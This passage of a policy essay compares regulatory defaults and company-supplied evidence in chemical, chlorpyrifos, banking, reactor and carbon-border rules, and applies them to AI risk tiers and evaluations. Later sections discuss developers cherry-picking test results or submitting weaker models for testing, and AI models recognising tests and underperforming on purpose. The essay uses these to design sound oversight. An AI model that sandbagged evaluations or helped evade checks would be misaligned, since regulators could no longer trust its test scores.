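Each factor of 10 covers several unknowns, so a measurement of one of them can't replace the whole factor. In 1994 the International Programme on Chemical Safety, which WHO ran with two other UN bodies, split each factor in two. The first part covers how much of the chemical reaches the organ it harms, which depends on uptake and breakdown, and the second covers how sensitive that organ is to the chemical. The parts are 4.0 and 2.5 for differences between species, which multiply to 10, and 3.16 each for differences among people.

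A company that has measured one part can use its own number for that part and keep the defaults for the other three. For example, if it finds that the same dose per kilogram leaves twice as much of the chemical in human volunteers' blood as in rats', its measured 2.0 replaces the default 4.0. The table shows the result for the no-effect dose of 50 mg/kg, and the result if human blood contained eight times as much as rat blood.

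| Species difference in uptake and breakdown | Total factor | Safe dose |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (default) | 4.0 × 2.5 × 10 = 100 | 0.5 mg/kg |
| 2.0 (measured) | 2.0 × 2.5 × 10 = 50 | 1.0 mg/kg |
| 8.0 (measured) | 8.0 × 2.5 × 10 = 200 | 0.25 mg/kg |

Data can therefore tighten a limit as well as relax it, but a company that expects to find 8.0 has little reason to run the study. WHO notes that the amount of data on a chemical often depends on its economic importance, and that the research is hardly worth doing when people's exposure is already far below the limit. So the studies are most likely to come from companies whose valuable products are close to a limit. A company that doesn't run a study has no result to report, even though US law requires pesticide companies to report evidence of harm that they come across.

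The factor for differences between people is harder to replace because somebody has to decide how much of the population the limit should cover. Suppose volunteers average 10 units of a chemical in their blood, with 90% of them below 15 and 97.5% below 20. Covering 90% of people gives a factor of 15 / 10 = 1.5 instead of the default 3.16, and a safe dose of about 1.05 mg/kg. Covering 97.5% gives a factor of 2.0 and a safe dose of about 0.79 mg/kg. The same measurements can support either limit, and WHO calls the choice a policy decision. A company that makes this choice has therefore replaced part of the threshold as well as the test.

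A single percentile can also miss a vulnerable group. If 3% of people carry a gene that makes them break the chemical down very slowly, a limit set to cover 95% of the population may leave out all of them. WHO wants assessors to calculate one factor for the whole population and another for the group, and to show both results to whoever sets the limit.

When data reduce the factor for one effect, the chemical's other effects still need checking. Suppose the 50 mg/kg was the no-effect dose for liver damage, and the measured 2.0 applies only to the substance that harms the liver. The chemical also damages kidneys, with a no-effect dose of 80 mg/kg and no data to replace the default factor. The liver result would allow 1.0 mg/kg, but the kidney result, still divided by 100, allows only 0.8, so the kidney limit applies. An AI regulator could use the same rule and keep the default for biology even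 when a developer has good evidence about its model's cyber abilities.

### How good the evidence must be

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, has addressed this question several times. Its 1983 report on risk assessment described a default as an assumption that an agency chooses, partly as a matter of policy, when there are no data to the contrary. The council wanted agencies to write down their defaults in advance and allow exceptions where the science supported them. Without written defaults, officials who wanted a particular result could choose assumptions for each chemical to produce it.

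In 1994 the council advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain the scientific and policy basis of each default, and to consider more formal criteria for departing from one. The committee could not agree on how strong the evidence for a departure should be. In one appendix, Adam Finkel argued for favouring the cautious assumption as long as it was plausible. In another, Roger McClellan and Warner North argued for making full use of the available science, even where it led to lower estimates of risk. They disagreed partly about toxicology and partly about whether it is worse to allow a harmful chemical or to restrict a harmless one.

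In its 2005 cancer guidelines, EPA seemed closer to the second view. It told assessors to start with all the relevant data and use a default only where the data ran out. Starting with the data shifts work from companies to EPA. Instead of a company having to show why EPA should abandon a default, EPA must deal with every study and rival theory before it can use one, and a company with a large research budget can keep supplying new studies and theories.

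The council's 2009 report, *Science and Decisions*, proposed a clearer standard, under which EPA should replace a default only when the alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. If the alternative is only about as plausible, EPA should keep the default but show how much the alternative would change the estimated risk. The council also asked for specific written criteria for particular defaults, because people could still disagree about what counts as "clearly superior". With such criteria, a company would know what a study had to show before starting it.

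The same report warned about what it called missing defaults. When nobody has tested a chemical for a particular harm, assessors often leave that harm out of the calculation, which amounts to assuming zero risk. Regulators who use a compute threshold treat AI models below it in much the same way.

### The extra factor for children

Congress wrote one default into law in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which requires EPA to apply an extra factor of 10 when it limits pesticide residues in food, to protect infants and children. The National Research Council had found three years earlier that the existing rules did not adequately account for them. The extra factor would cut the limit in the example from 0.5 to 0.05 mg/kg.

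EPA's *Chlorpyrifos; Tolerance Revocation* (2024) explains that the agency may use a different factor only if "reliable data" show that it will be safe for infants and children. A company could therefore submit every study EPA asked for and still not get the factor removed, if the studies showed that young animals are unusually sensitive. This test is stricter than the one in the European Commission's AI guidelines, which require only arguments that manifestly call the presumption into question. But Congress left EPA to decide which data count as reliable.

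### Chlorpyrifos: two factors replaced and one kept

The longest dispute over the children's factor concerns chlorpyrifos, an insecticide registered in the United States since 1965. It blocks an enzyme that nerves need to work properly. EPA starts its calculation from the dose that blocks 10% of this enzyme in red blood cells, because the data on that effect are the best.

EPA accepted data in place of the first two defaults. A computer model of how the body absorbs, breaks down and reacts to chlorpyrifos estimates the human dose directly, so EPA no longer needs a species factor. The model also covers some of the variation among people, so EPA's 2020 assessment used a human factor of 4 for most groups. It kept 10 for women of childbearing age because the model did not represent pregnancy. Scientists at Dow, the main manufacturer for many years, had helped develop the model. EPA's outside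 scientific panel reviewed it in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and EPA significantly improved it in response.

EPA kept the third factor, the one for children, because of evidence that chlorpyrifos exposure before birth may affect children's development, which the model does not predict. Columbia University researchers followed mothers and children in New York and measured chlorpyrifos in umbilical cord blood. At age three, the more exposed children scored 6.5 points lower on a test of movement skills. At seven, each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with a 1.4% lower IQ and a 2.8% lower working memory score.

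The study had serious gaps. It measured exposure only once, and the mothers had also been exposed to similar pesticides. Nobody knew when or how heavily people had sprayed their apartments, and EPA could not get the raw data to check the results. In 2016 the outside panel advised against using the blood measurements directly to set a limit. But it also worried that 10% enzyme inhibition might not be a cautious enough starting point, since the mothers probably had less inhibition than that. If so, chlorpyrifos may harm a child's brain at doses that look safe in the model, even if the model predicts enzyme inhibition accurately.

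The evidence was too weak for EPA to set a new starting dose, but strong enough that the agency could not rule out the danger. EPA kept the extra factor because it needed reliable data showing safety before it could drop it. A regulator with the burden of proving harm to children would probably have dropped the factor.

EPA (2022) rejected objections to its ban on chlorpyrifos in food, some of which challenged the decision to keep the children's factor. The agency had been less definite two years earlier, when EPA (2020) based its proposed measures on the factor of 10 but also published results with a factor of 1, which is the same as no extra factor. Publishing both sets of results looks like what the National Research Council had recommended in 2009 for cases when an alternative is not clearly better than the default. It also showed companies how much they could gain by getting the factor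 removed.

### Seventeen years of petitions and court orders

The environmental groups Pesticide Action Network and Natural Resources Defense Council petitioned EPA in September 2007 to end all use of chlorpyrifos on food. In October 2015, under a court order, the agency proposed to do so because it could not conclude that total exposure, particularly from drinking water, was safe. In March 2017 it rejected the petition, which let farmers keep using chlorpyrifos, and said it would settle the science in its regular review of the pesticide.

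The delay undid much of the protection that the cautious default factor should have given children. The law allows a pesticide residue in food only if EPA finds it safe, but existing permissions stayed in force while the agency studied the question, so the factor had no effect until EPA applied it in a final decision.

In April 2021 a federal appeals court criticized EPA's "interminable delay" and gave the agency 60 days to revoke the permissions or cut them back to a level it could show was safe. In August EPA revoked all of them. Growers and a manufacturer sued, and in November 2023 another appeals court overturned the ban. The court found that EPA had identified 11 crops in 2020 on which use might be safe, but had failed to consider keeping the permissions for those crops. The ruling restored all the old permissions, even though EPA had found that the uses they covered were unsafe in combination.

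In December 2024 EPA proposed to keep the permissions for those 11 crops, which include apples, soybeans and wheat, and to revoke the rest. Manufacturers had already asked to cancel the other food uses. EPA (2024) estimated that the change could reduce the average amount applied each year by 70%. The companies have so far complied by giving up crops, which brings exposure below the limit while the factor for children stays at 10.

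In its proposal for a limited ban on chlorpyrifos, EPA found the remaining uses safe. Earthjustice's *EPA Proposes Limited Ban on Chlorpyrifos Pesticide* is therefore not quite right to object that the agency would not decide this until 2026. But EPA based the finding on its 2020 assessments and said that its continuing review might change the conclusion. The agency also planned to add results from new laboratory tests of how chemicals affect the developing brain.

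In January 2026 EPA's *Chlorpyrifos* page still described the rule as a proposal. *Chlorpyrifos Parkinson's Lawsuit Puts Pesticide Exposure Back in Spotlight* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that product labels still allowed use on the 11 crops and that the review was continuing. Such delays are common. About 800 pesticide reviews were due by 1 October 2026, and National Law Review's *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026) reports that EPA had completed few of them. A draft farm bill would extend the deadline to 2031. Countries in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, have agreed to phase out chlorpyrifos from 16 December 2026, with some exemptions. The United States has never ratified the treaty.

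### How often the defaults give way

No one has a good count of how often regulators replace the default factors across all chemicals. In 2005 WHO wrote that suitable data "may be available only rarely", and that the existing data mostly covered how different species absorb and break down chemicals. Replacing the human components of the factors requires measurements from people, which researchers must obtain ethically and which few companies can collect for an industrial chemical.

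EPA drops the children's factor much more readily. Olga Naidenko of the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, reviewed the agency's assessments of 47 pesticides in 2020. She found that EPA had kept an extra factor in only about one in eight of its assessments of exposure through food. Her review left out the family of insecticides that includes chlorpyrifos, for which EPA usually kept one. Pesticide companies have to submit many animal studies, and a full set may justify dropping the factor, so the low rate does not prove that EPA was careless. Still, a default that the regulator sets aside in most cases no longer works much like a presumption, even if each decision looks reasonable.

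Industry scientists complain of the opposite problem, that regulators cling to defaults when better evidence is available. Chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, is a good example. In 1998 EPA concluded from new research that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a threshold dose, and proposed a health goal of 300 parts per billion. It then went back to its default goal of zero, saying that it needed more time to consider the evidence. In 2000 a federal appeals court threw out the zero goal because the law required EPA to use the best available science, which EPA had already said supported a threshold. Officials may think defaults are safer for their careers, since they are unlikely to be blamed personally for following the usual rule.

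Environmental groups worry more about who supplies the new evidence. In the best-known comparison, from 2005, Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes counted 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Of the 104 with government funding, 94 reported harmful or other significant effects, while none of the 11 with industry funding did. This gap can't show which group was right, because academic laboratories may be more likely to publish when they find an effect, and industry studies often use more animals and standard procedures. German banks' risk estimates are better evidence of bias, because researchers could check them against how many borrowers actually defaulted.

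In 1998 a laboratory working for Dow tested the pesticide chlorpyrifos on pregnant rats and their young, and reported no special danger to the developing brain. Axel Mie, Christina Rudén and Philippe Grandjean reanalysed the raw data in 2018 and found changes in the size of one brain region at every dose tested, which the laboratory's summary had not mentioned. The laboratory had also given some animals lead, which is known to harm developing brains, to check that its tests could detect such harm, but the behavioural tests found no effect from the lead either.

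The result with lead matters more than who paid for the study. A test that misses a known poison can't provide reliable evidence that another chemical is safe, even if everyone involved was honest. Regulators could require proof that a test detects a known poison before they accept its finding of no effect, and could also require companies to hand over the raw data. Neither condition would have blocked the chloroform research. European experts considered the brain measurements in 2019 and concluded that they could not set a safe dose for chlorpyrifos, partly because they also suspected that it damages genes. EU law does not allow a pesticide on the market without evidence that it is safe, and the EU banned chlorpyrifos in 2020, according to The New Lede's *Long-term exposure to a common pesticide speeds up aging in fish*.

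## What keeps substitution protective: the cases compared

The EU took chlorpyrifos off the market because nobody could show that it was safe, while American law let farmers keep using it during years of argument over much of the same evidence. When a company's data may replace a default, whether people stay protected therefore depends on the quality of the data, but also on who sets the limit, what applies in the meantime and who checks the result. The eight cases differ on these last three points.

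| Case | Default | What the company may replace | Who reviews | Floor | How errors surface | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety frameworks | None from a regulator | Test, threshold and safeguard | The company, with some outside comment | None | Company disclosures, incidents | Stricter safeguards in some doubtful cases; reworded thresholds and a weaker promise to pause |
| SB 1047 as introduced | Strict tier above 10^26 operations | The test | Nobody had to approve | Some incident reporting | Incident reports, lawsuits | Exemption removed, then a veto |
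| EU AI Act | Strict tier above 10^25 FLOP | The test of whether a model matches the leaders | European Commission | Ordinary duties for general-purpose models | New notifications, scientists' alerts, the press | No published decisions on rebuttals |
| US laws and proposals | Compute and money decide who has duties | Test and threshold | Nobody under state law; outside evaluators in most federal proposals | None in force | Incident reports, whistleblowers | Three state laws, no federal one |
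| Bank capital | Standard risk weights | The estimate of risk | Bank supervisors | 72.5% of the standard result, once fully applied | Back-testing, comparisons between banks, losses | Low estimates where they saved capital |
| Reactor cooling | Appendix K assumptions | The calculation | NRC | Fixed temperature and oxidation limits | Experiments, compulsory error reports | Both methods allowed since 1988; less margin where plants raise power |
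| Aircraft | None for hazard ratings | The hazard rating | FAA, largely through the manufacturer's staff | None for the rating | Flight tests, crashes | 346 deaths; delegation kept but tightened |
| Chemicals | Factor of 100, and 10 more for children | Measured parts of the factors | EPA and outside scientists | None on the factors | Later studies, reanalysis of raw data | For chlorpyrifos, two factors replaced, one kept, years of delay |

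Reactor cooling looks like the best of these, but large pipe breaks are so rare that real accidents have hardly tested the models. The eight cases differ too much to prove that any single rule works, but they can show how a rule fails, which is more useful to somebody drafting a law.

### Who draws the line, and what applies until somebody decides

When the NRC allowed realistic models, it kept the 2,200°F limit, so a better calculation could only change the estimate of how close a reactor would come to it. AI companies that write their own frameworks can change both the estimate and the limit, which is a strong reason for the regulator to keep control of the threshold. The drawback is that a regulator can be slow to update it. The NRC still hasn't changed its limits after research called them into question, while a developer might have updated its own threshold in a month.

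AI regulators also know less than the NRC did about where to draw the line. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight, then moving towards specific rules. They assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They want close oversight because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

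Few governments have set a threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on AI and found that governments tend to agree on naming methods of checking but not on stating thresholds. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the provisions and assessment by an independent third party in 30. Some provisions include both and let the company choose.

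A workable compromise is to let the developer propose a threshold but require the regulator's consent to change it once the regulator has adopted it. Under this rule, Anthropic would have needed approval for its May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons before judging Mythos 5 against it two weeks later. The regulator might well have approved the new wording.

A default also has to bind companies during a dispute. The EU AI Act does this by keeping the strict duties in force until the Commission accepts a provider's arguments. The default for chlorpyrifos didn't bind, because old permissions stayed valid during the dispute. Whether a bill's default binds depends on what a company may do before officials have decided. Under OpenAI's proposal, for example, a company could release its model once the evaluation deadline had passed.

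Keeping the default in force while a regulator reviews a company's claim is hard on the company if the claim is good and the regulator is slow. In the EU, a deadline for the Commission would help if missing it meant that the Commission had to publish its reasons for the delay or that the provider could appeal quickly.

A floor is the simplest protection against a substitute that is badly wrong. Basel's output floor limits the damage from a bank's model even when the supervisor has missed its flaws, although a moderately biased model stays above the floor and keeps its whole advantage. An AI tier has no obvious equivalent of Basel's 72.5%, because it makes little sense to impose half of a duty to guard a model's weights. The floor would instead be a list of duties that no evaluation can remove. Incident reporting belongs on the list because it costs little and is one of the few ways to find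 out that a model was wrongly cleared. In the EU, that duty applies only in the strict tier, so it no longer applies to a wrongly cleared model. Whether to include protection against sophisticated thieves is harder to decide, because it is expensive and a harmless translation model hardly needs it.

### Choosing among test results

Suppose a regulator measures a dangerous ability on a scale where danger starts at 70, and a model's true level is 75. Each test has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10. The model should be in the strict tier, but it will score below 70 on about 31% of tests.

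If the developer runs five independent tests and submits only the lowest, the chance of a reading below 70 is

1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 84%

Nobody has to falsify anything. The developer only has to decide, perhaps sincerely, that the four higher readings came from flawed tests.

The regulator can ask for a cautious bound instead of a best estimate. A 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard deviations to the result, so a single test has to score below 70 − 16.45 = 53.55 to count. Averaging five tests reduces the standard deviation to 10/√5 ≈ 4.5, so the average only has to be below about 62.6. The last column shows how each rule treats a harmless model with a true level of 50.

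| Rule for clearing a model | Dangerous model (75) cleared | Harmless model (50) cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One reading below 70 | 31% | 98% |
| Lowest of five readings below 70 | 84% | Over 99% |
| One reading, with its 95% bound below 70 | 1.6% | 64% |
| Lowest of five, with its 95% bound below 70 | 7.7% | Over 99% |
| Average of five, with its 95% bound below 70 | 0.3% | Over 99% |

With a single test, the cautious bound keeps more than a third of these harmless models in the strict tier. Averaging five tests fixes this problem and also makes false clearance rarer. So an honest developer with a harmless model benefits from a rule requiring it to submit all its test results, as long as it can afford the extra tests.

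Companies do select results when the rules let them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI systems, and withdraw scores. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. The parallel is loose, because those were different models and the companies wanted high scores. But if a developer tested the dangerous model above 27 times, it would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one reading that satisfied the 95% bound.

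To prevent this, the developer has to register its tests beforehand and hand over every result, including those from abandoned runs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns about teams that run three trials and publish the one with a positive result. The register also has to be detailed, because a developer that registered only "a biology test" could still choose among dozens of versions of it. The paper also warns about studies that omit the model version, prompts or settings, since small changes in a prompt can alter the outcome substantially.

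The objection to registering tests in advance is that fixed tests can miss new risks, which is why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests ahead of time. OpenAI's discovery that a faulty harness had held down its model's score is an example of a problem no developer would have foreseen when registering its tests. A developer should therefore be able to add tests later, and the reviewer should count them if they point to more danger, but a new test should not replace a registered one unless the reviewer has rerun it. This rule is a little unfair to a developer that finds a real fault in a test with an alarming result, because the developer would have to wait for the rerun.

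These calculations all assume that the tests' errors are independent. Suppose poor elicitation makes every test read 15 points too low. The average of five tests then clears the dangerous model 72% of the time, even with the cautious bound. The average of twenty clears it more than 99% of the time, because extra tests narrow the uncertainty without correcting the shared error. A faulty equation in a reactor model would likewise affect all 59 runs.

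A regulator can allow for shared error by demanding a wider margin. If the bound had to be below 55, the rate at which the dangerous model is cleared would fall back to 0.3%. But a harmless model at 50 whose tests had no shared error would be cleared only 30% of the time. To choose the margin, the regulator has to estimate how much all the testers are missing, which nobody can currently do with much confidence.

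### When a bad applicant has reason to try

Even if a test has a low error rate, a developer that already suspects its model is dangerous may be tempted to take the test and hope to pass by luck. Economists and statisticians have studied this problem using the example of drug trials. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), a company can pay $10 million to test a drug that it knows doesn't work. If approval is worth little, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) considers approval worth $1 billion. A 5% chance of passing by luck is then worth $50 million, so the company expects to make $40 million from the trial. If the regulator cut that chance to 0.5%, the company would expect to lose $5 million.

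The same reasoning gives a limit for any test:

largest relief that doesn't tempt a bad applicant = cost of testing / chance of false clearance

Suppose each AI test costs $1 million. If a developer can earn relief with one plain reading below 70, that relief can safely be worth only about $3 million. The limit rises to about $60 million with the cautious bound, and to about $1.7 billion when the bound is used with the average of five registered tests. Five tests allow more relief partly because they cost more, but mostly because they rarely clear a dangerous model. A fine for wrongly claiming an exemption has the same effect as a more expensive test.

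The relief can be partial. In the setting of *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026), the regulator decides how widely a company may market a treatment, and the company agrees to the costs and rewards before it generates any data. An AI regulator could likewise allow release to a limited number of customers on modest evidence and full release on stronger evidence. That would suit a developer that wants to start selling while it finishes its tests.

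This approach deters an applicant that knows its product is bad and weighs the financial consequences. It does not prevent sincere mistakes such as Boeing's hazard rating, which the company seems to have believed. The regulator also has to know the chance of false clearance, and shared errors hide that chance.

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when such rules can keep out every non-compliant company and still attract every compliant one, assuming the regulator sees only a service's outputs. They prove that rules can do both only if any random mixture of non-compliant services is itself non-compliant (the set of such services must also be closed, a technical condition). Checklists usually fail this requirement.

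A hypothetical rule puts a service in the strict tier if it completes at least 20% of a set of dangerous biology tasks or at least 20% of a set of cyber tasks. A developer has one model that completes 30% of the biology tasks and none of the cyber tasks, and another with the reverse scores. Both belong in the strict tier. If the developer sells a service that sends each request to one of the two at random, the service averages 15% in each field and avoids the strict tier. It is no safer, because a user who gets a useless answer can ask again.

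The regulator could close the gap by refusing every service whose two scores add up to 20% or more, but it would then also refuse a single model that scored 15% in both fields, which the original rule allowed. Testing each model separately is better, but the reviewer has to see inside the service to do it. The EU and American proposals that give evaluators access to the models themselves are therefore sounder than any scheme that relies on the public product.

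### Repetition, expiry and the staff to say no

The NRC could check a company's model against its own computer codes, and economists could compare what several banks said about the same borrower. In both cases, an outsider could reach a different answer from the company's. But Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms, so another team repeating them would have got the same reassuring result. A second evaluator therefore has to be free to design a different test as well as repeat the first.

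For AI, even the repetition is still incomplete. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches the first, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

Approval should lapse when the product changes, as MCAS shows. Boeing gave the software more power over the tail without updating the formal safety assessment. But AI models change far more often than aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that each finding state its assumptions and expire automatically when one of them fails. If every small update voided a clearance, developers would never have a valid one for long. California requires less. According to Brookings'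 *What is California's AI safety law*, a developer must publish a report before it releases or modifies a frontier model, and review its framework every year.

The NRC's rule for error reports suggests a solution, because it adds up small changes until they pass a limit. Suppose a model is cleared at 58 on the scale above, and then gets five updates that each raise its level by 3 points. No single update looks important, but the model is now at 73. The developer should compare each version with the one the regulator cleared, not with the previous one. New tools should count as changes too. The MAX's angle-of-attack sensors had not changed, but they became dangerous when Boeing connected them to MCAS.

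All of this depends on the reviewer having enough skilled staff to be able to refuse. The NRC had only a few reactor models to review, but the FAA and the German bank supervisors had far more work than they could check closely. Understaffing does less harm where the default binds, because companies stay in the strict tier while they wait. But a long queue of angry companies pressures the regulator to approve them without close review or to delegate the work, and the FAA ended up letting Boeing review the safety documents for MCAS.

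### What AI regulators can't borrow

A bank's trading model makes about 250 predictions a year that the bank can check the next day. A developer that released four models a year would need more than 60 years to collect as many results, and most of them would be weak evidence, since a dangerous ability may go unused or unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart add that there may be few generations of models before a dangerous one, so evaluators might not have time to build a track record.

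By retesting old models, regulators could build a partial record of how much developers' evaluations miss. A year after a model is cleared, an independent evaluator would test it again with the best new prompts and tools and compare the result with the one the developer reported. After a few dozen models, the regulator would have a rough figure for the margin it should demand. This works only if developers keep old versions available, and it can't reveal an ability that evaluators still don't know how to draw out.

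Even that record is less useful because AI models change so fast that a margin estimated on last year's models may be wrong for this year's. Steel tubes and rat livers, by contrast, behave as they did in 1988, so an experiment from then still applies.

Because there are so few frontier developers, nobody can compare a dozen independent estimates for the same AI model, as economists did with borrowers, unless the regulator arranges it. But the small number also means that a regulator could study each developer as closely as the NRC studied its reactor models.

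Unlike borrowers' accounts or fuel rods, AI models may also recognise a test. If a model underperforms whenever it notices an evaluation, every evaluator gets the same falsely low score, and registration, averaging and repetition do not correct it. A developer could check for such underperformance by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks and seeing whether the score jumps.

### A default with a mark-up

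The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) has another way to get companies to produce evidence. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods have had to pay for the carbon emitted in making them. Mondaq's *Operationalisation And Simplification Of The EU CBAM* explains that for most goods importers may choose between the producer's actual emissions and a default value. The default is usually the average for the exporting country plus a mark-up.

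The mark-up for most goods is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, according to a draft reported in S&P Global's *EU CBAM committee approves revised default, benchmark carbon intensity values* (2025). Suppose a country's steel mills emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. With the 30% mark-up, the 2028 default is 2.6 tonnes. At an assumed carbon price of €80 per tonne, and leaving aside other adjustments, a mill that emits 1.8 tonnes saves its customer €64 per tonne of steel by proving its emissions. A mill that emits 2.4 tonnes, somewhat more than average, also gains from proving its emissions.

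Officially, the mark-up instead accounts for mills that are dirtier than their country's average, according to the recitals on Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a page of a Norwegian database of EU law. The British government is more direct about its own levy, which starts in January 2027 with a 10% mark-up for most goods. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) reports the government's principle that using a default should bring no advantage over finding out the actual figure.

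Two other features of the EU scheme are worth copying. If nobody knows which country a steel component came from, the importer must use the value for the worst country, so it gains nothing by not knowing. Under the same rule, an AI developer that couldn't say which model it had built on would get the strictest assumption. The Commission also phased the mark-up in, partly because there might be too few qualified verifiers at first. According to National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), verifiers generally have to visit a plant in the first year and at least once every two years after that.

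Letting developers choose freely between the default and their own evaluations would be dangerous for AI. A mill that emits 3 tonnes can use the default of 2.6 and pay for less carbon than it produced. The EU can tolerate this because a few underpriced tonnes do little damage. A developer whose model is more dangerous than the default assumes would also use the default and withhold its own results, and one such model could do more harm than all the others combined. An AI law therefore has to require developers to report bad results and let the regulator move a model into a higher risk category.

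Accurate evidence can also mislead. The EU has provisionally agreed on measures against "harmful resource shuffling", according to SteelOrbis' *EU strengthens CBAM with broader product coverage and stricter compliance rules*. In resource shuffling, producers send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, so every verified figure is true but total emissions stay the same. A developer could similarly submit a weaker version of its model for testing while using a stronger one internally. The EU measures would let officials demand proof that the goods came from the declared plant. An evaluator would likewise need proof that the model it tested is the one the developer uses.

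The CBAM defaults contained mistakes. In January 2026 a German distributor, Gerber Steel, complained about missing and implausible figures for Taiwanese stainless steel, as SteelOrbis' *Gerber Steel warns EU of serious errors in CBAM default values* (2026) reported. In July the Commission retroactively corrected values for Taiwan and several other countries. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1740* (2026) explains that officials had made transcription errors while assembling the tables in a hurry. A company should be able to challenge a faulty default without first paying for a full evaluation of its own.

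### Small developers and captured regulators

The best objection to the scheme may be that it favours large companies. METR put the cost of its example protocol at a few million dollars. For the translation company, $3 million is about 2% of the $140 million it spends on training. A company training at 10^25 FLOP would spend roughly $7 million at the same prices, so $3 million would be more than 40% of its training cost. The small company would probably stay in the strict tier however harmless its model was, while a large one could pay for good evidence and leave. Cost similarly kept most German banks from using their own ratings.

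The carbon levy deals with this by exempting anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes a year of the main goods. Mondaq cites the claim that this exempts 90% of operators while keeping at least 99% of emissions in scope. The exemption works because emissions rise with the weight of the goods. A developer's revenue is a less reliable guide to danger, since a small company can distil a strong model from a larger one's outputs.

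It seems better to make the evidence cheaper. A public body could run a standard set of tests at a low fixed price for developers under a certain size, and publish results that others could build on. These developers would still have to meet the same standard. The testing would cost public money and take up the time of already scarce evaluators, so it is better suited to models near the compute threshold than to all models above it.

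The other general objection is regulatory capture, since a company that can't win over a legislature may still win over the officials who decide on its evaluation. But fixed defaults attract lobbying too. An adviser quoted by S&P Global said that Europe's steel industry wanted the highest possible default values, especially for Chinese steel, and got them for most products. Fertiliser has a mark-up of only 1%, which S&P Global reported a European commissioner defended as a way to avoid price increases. A large AI developer might similarly support a very strict default, together with tests that its smaller rivals could not afford.

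Everyone can see a captured default, and a rival or a newspaper can attack it. A regulator that approves evaluations one at a time can give way a little in each of fifty decisions without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic suggests that an agency should hold all equally capable models to the same standard, and that developers should have a quick route to the courts. These measures would protect developers from unfair refusals, but the public needs similar protection from unfair approvals, and outsiders can't object to decisions they never see. The regulator would therefore have to publish each approval with its reasons and let rivals, academics and campaigners challenge it.
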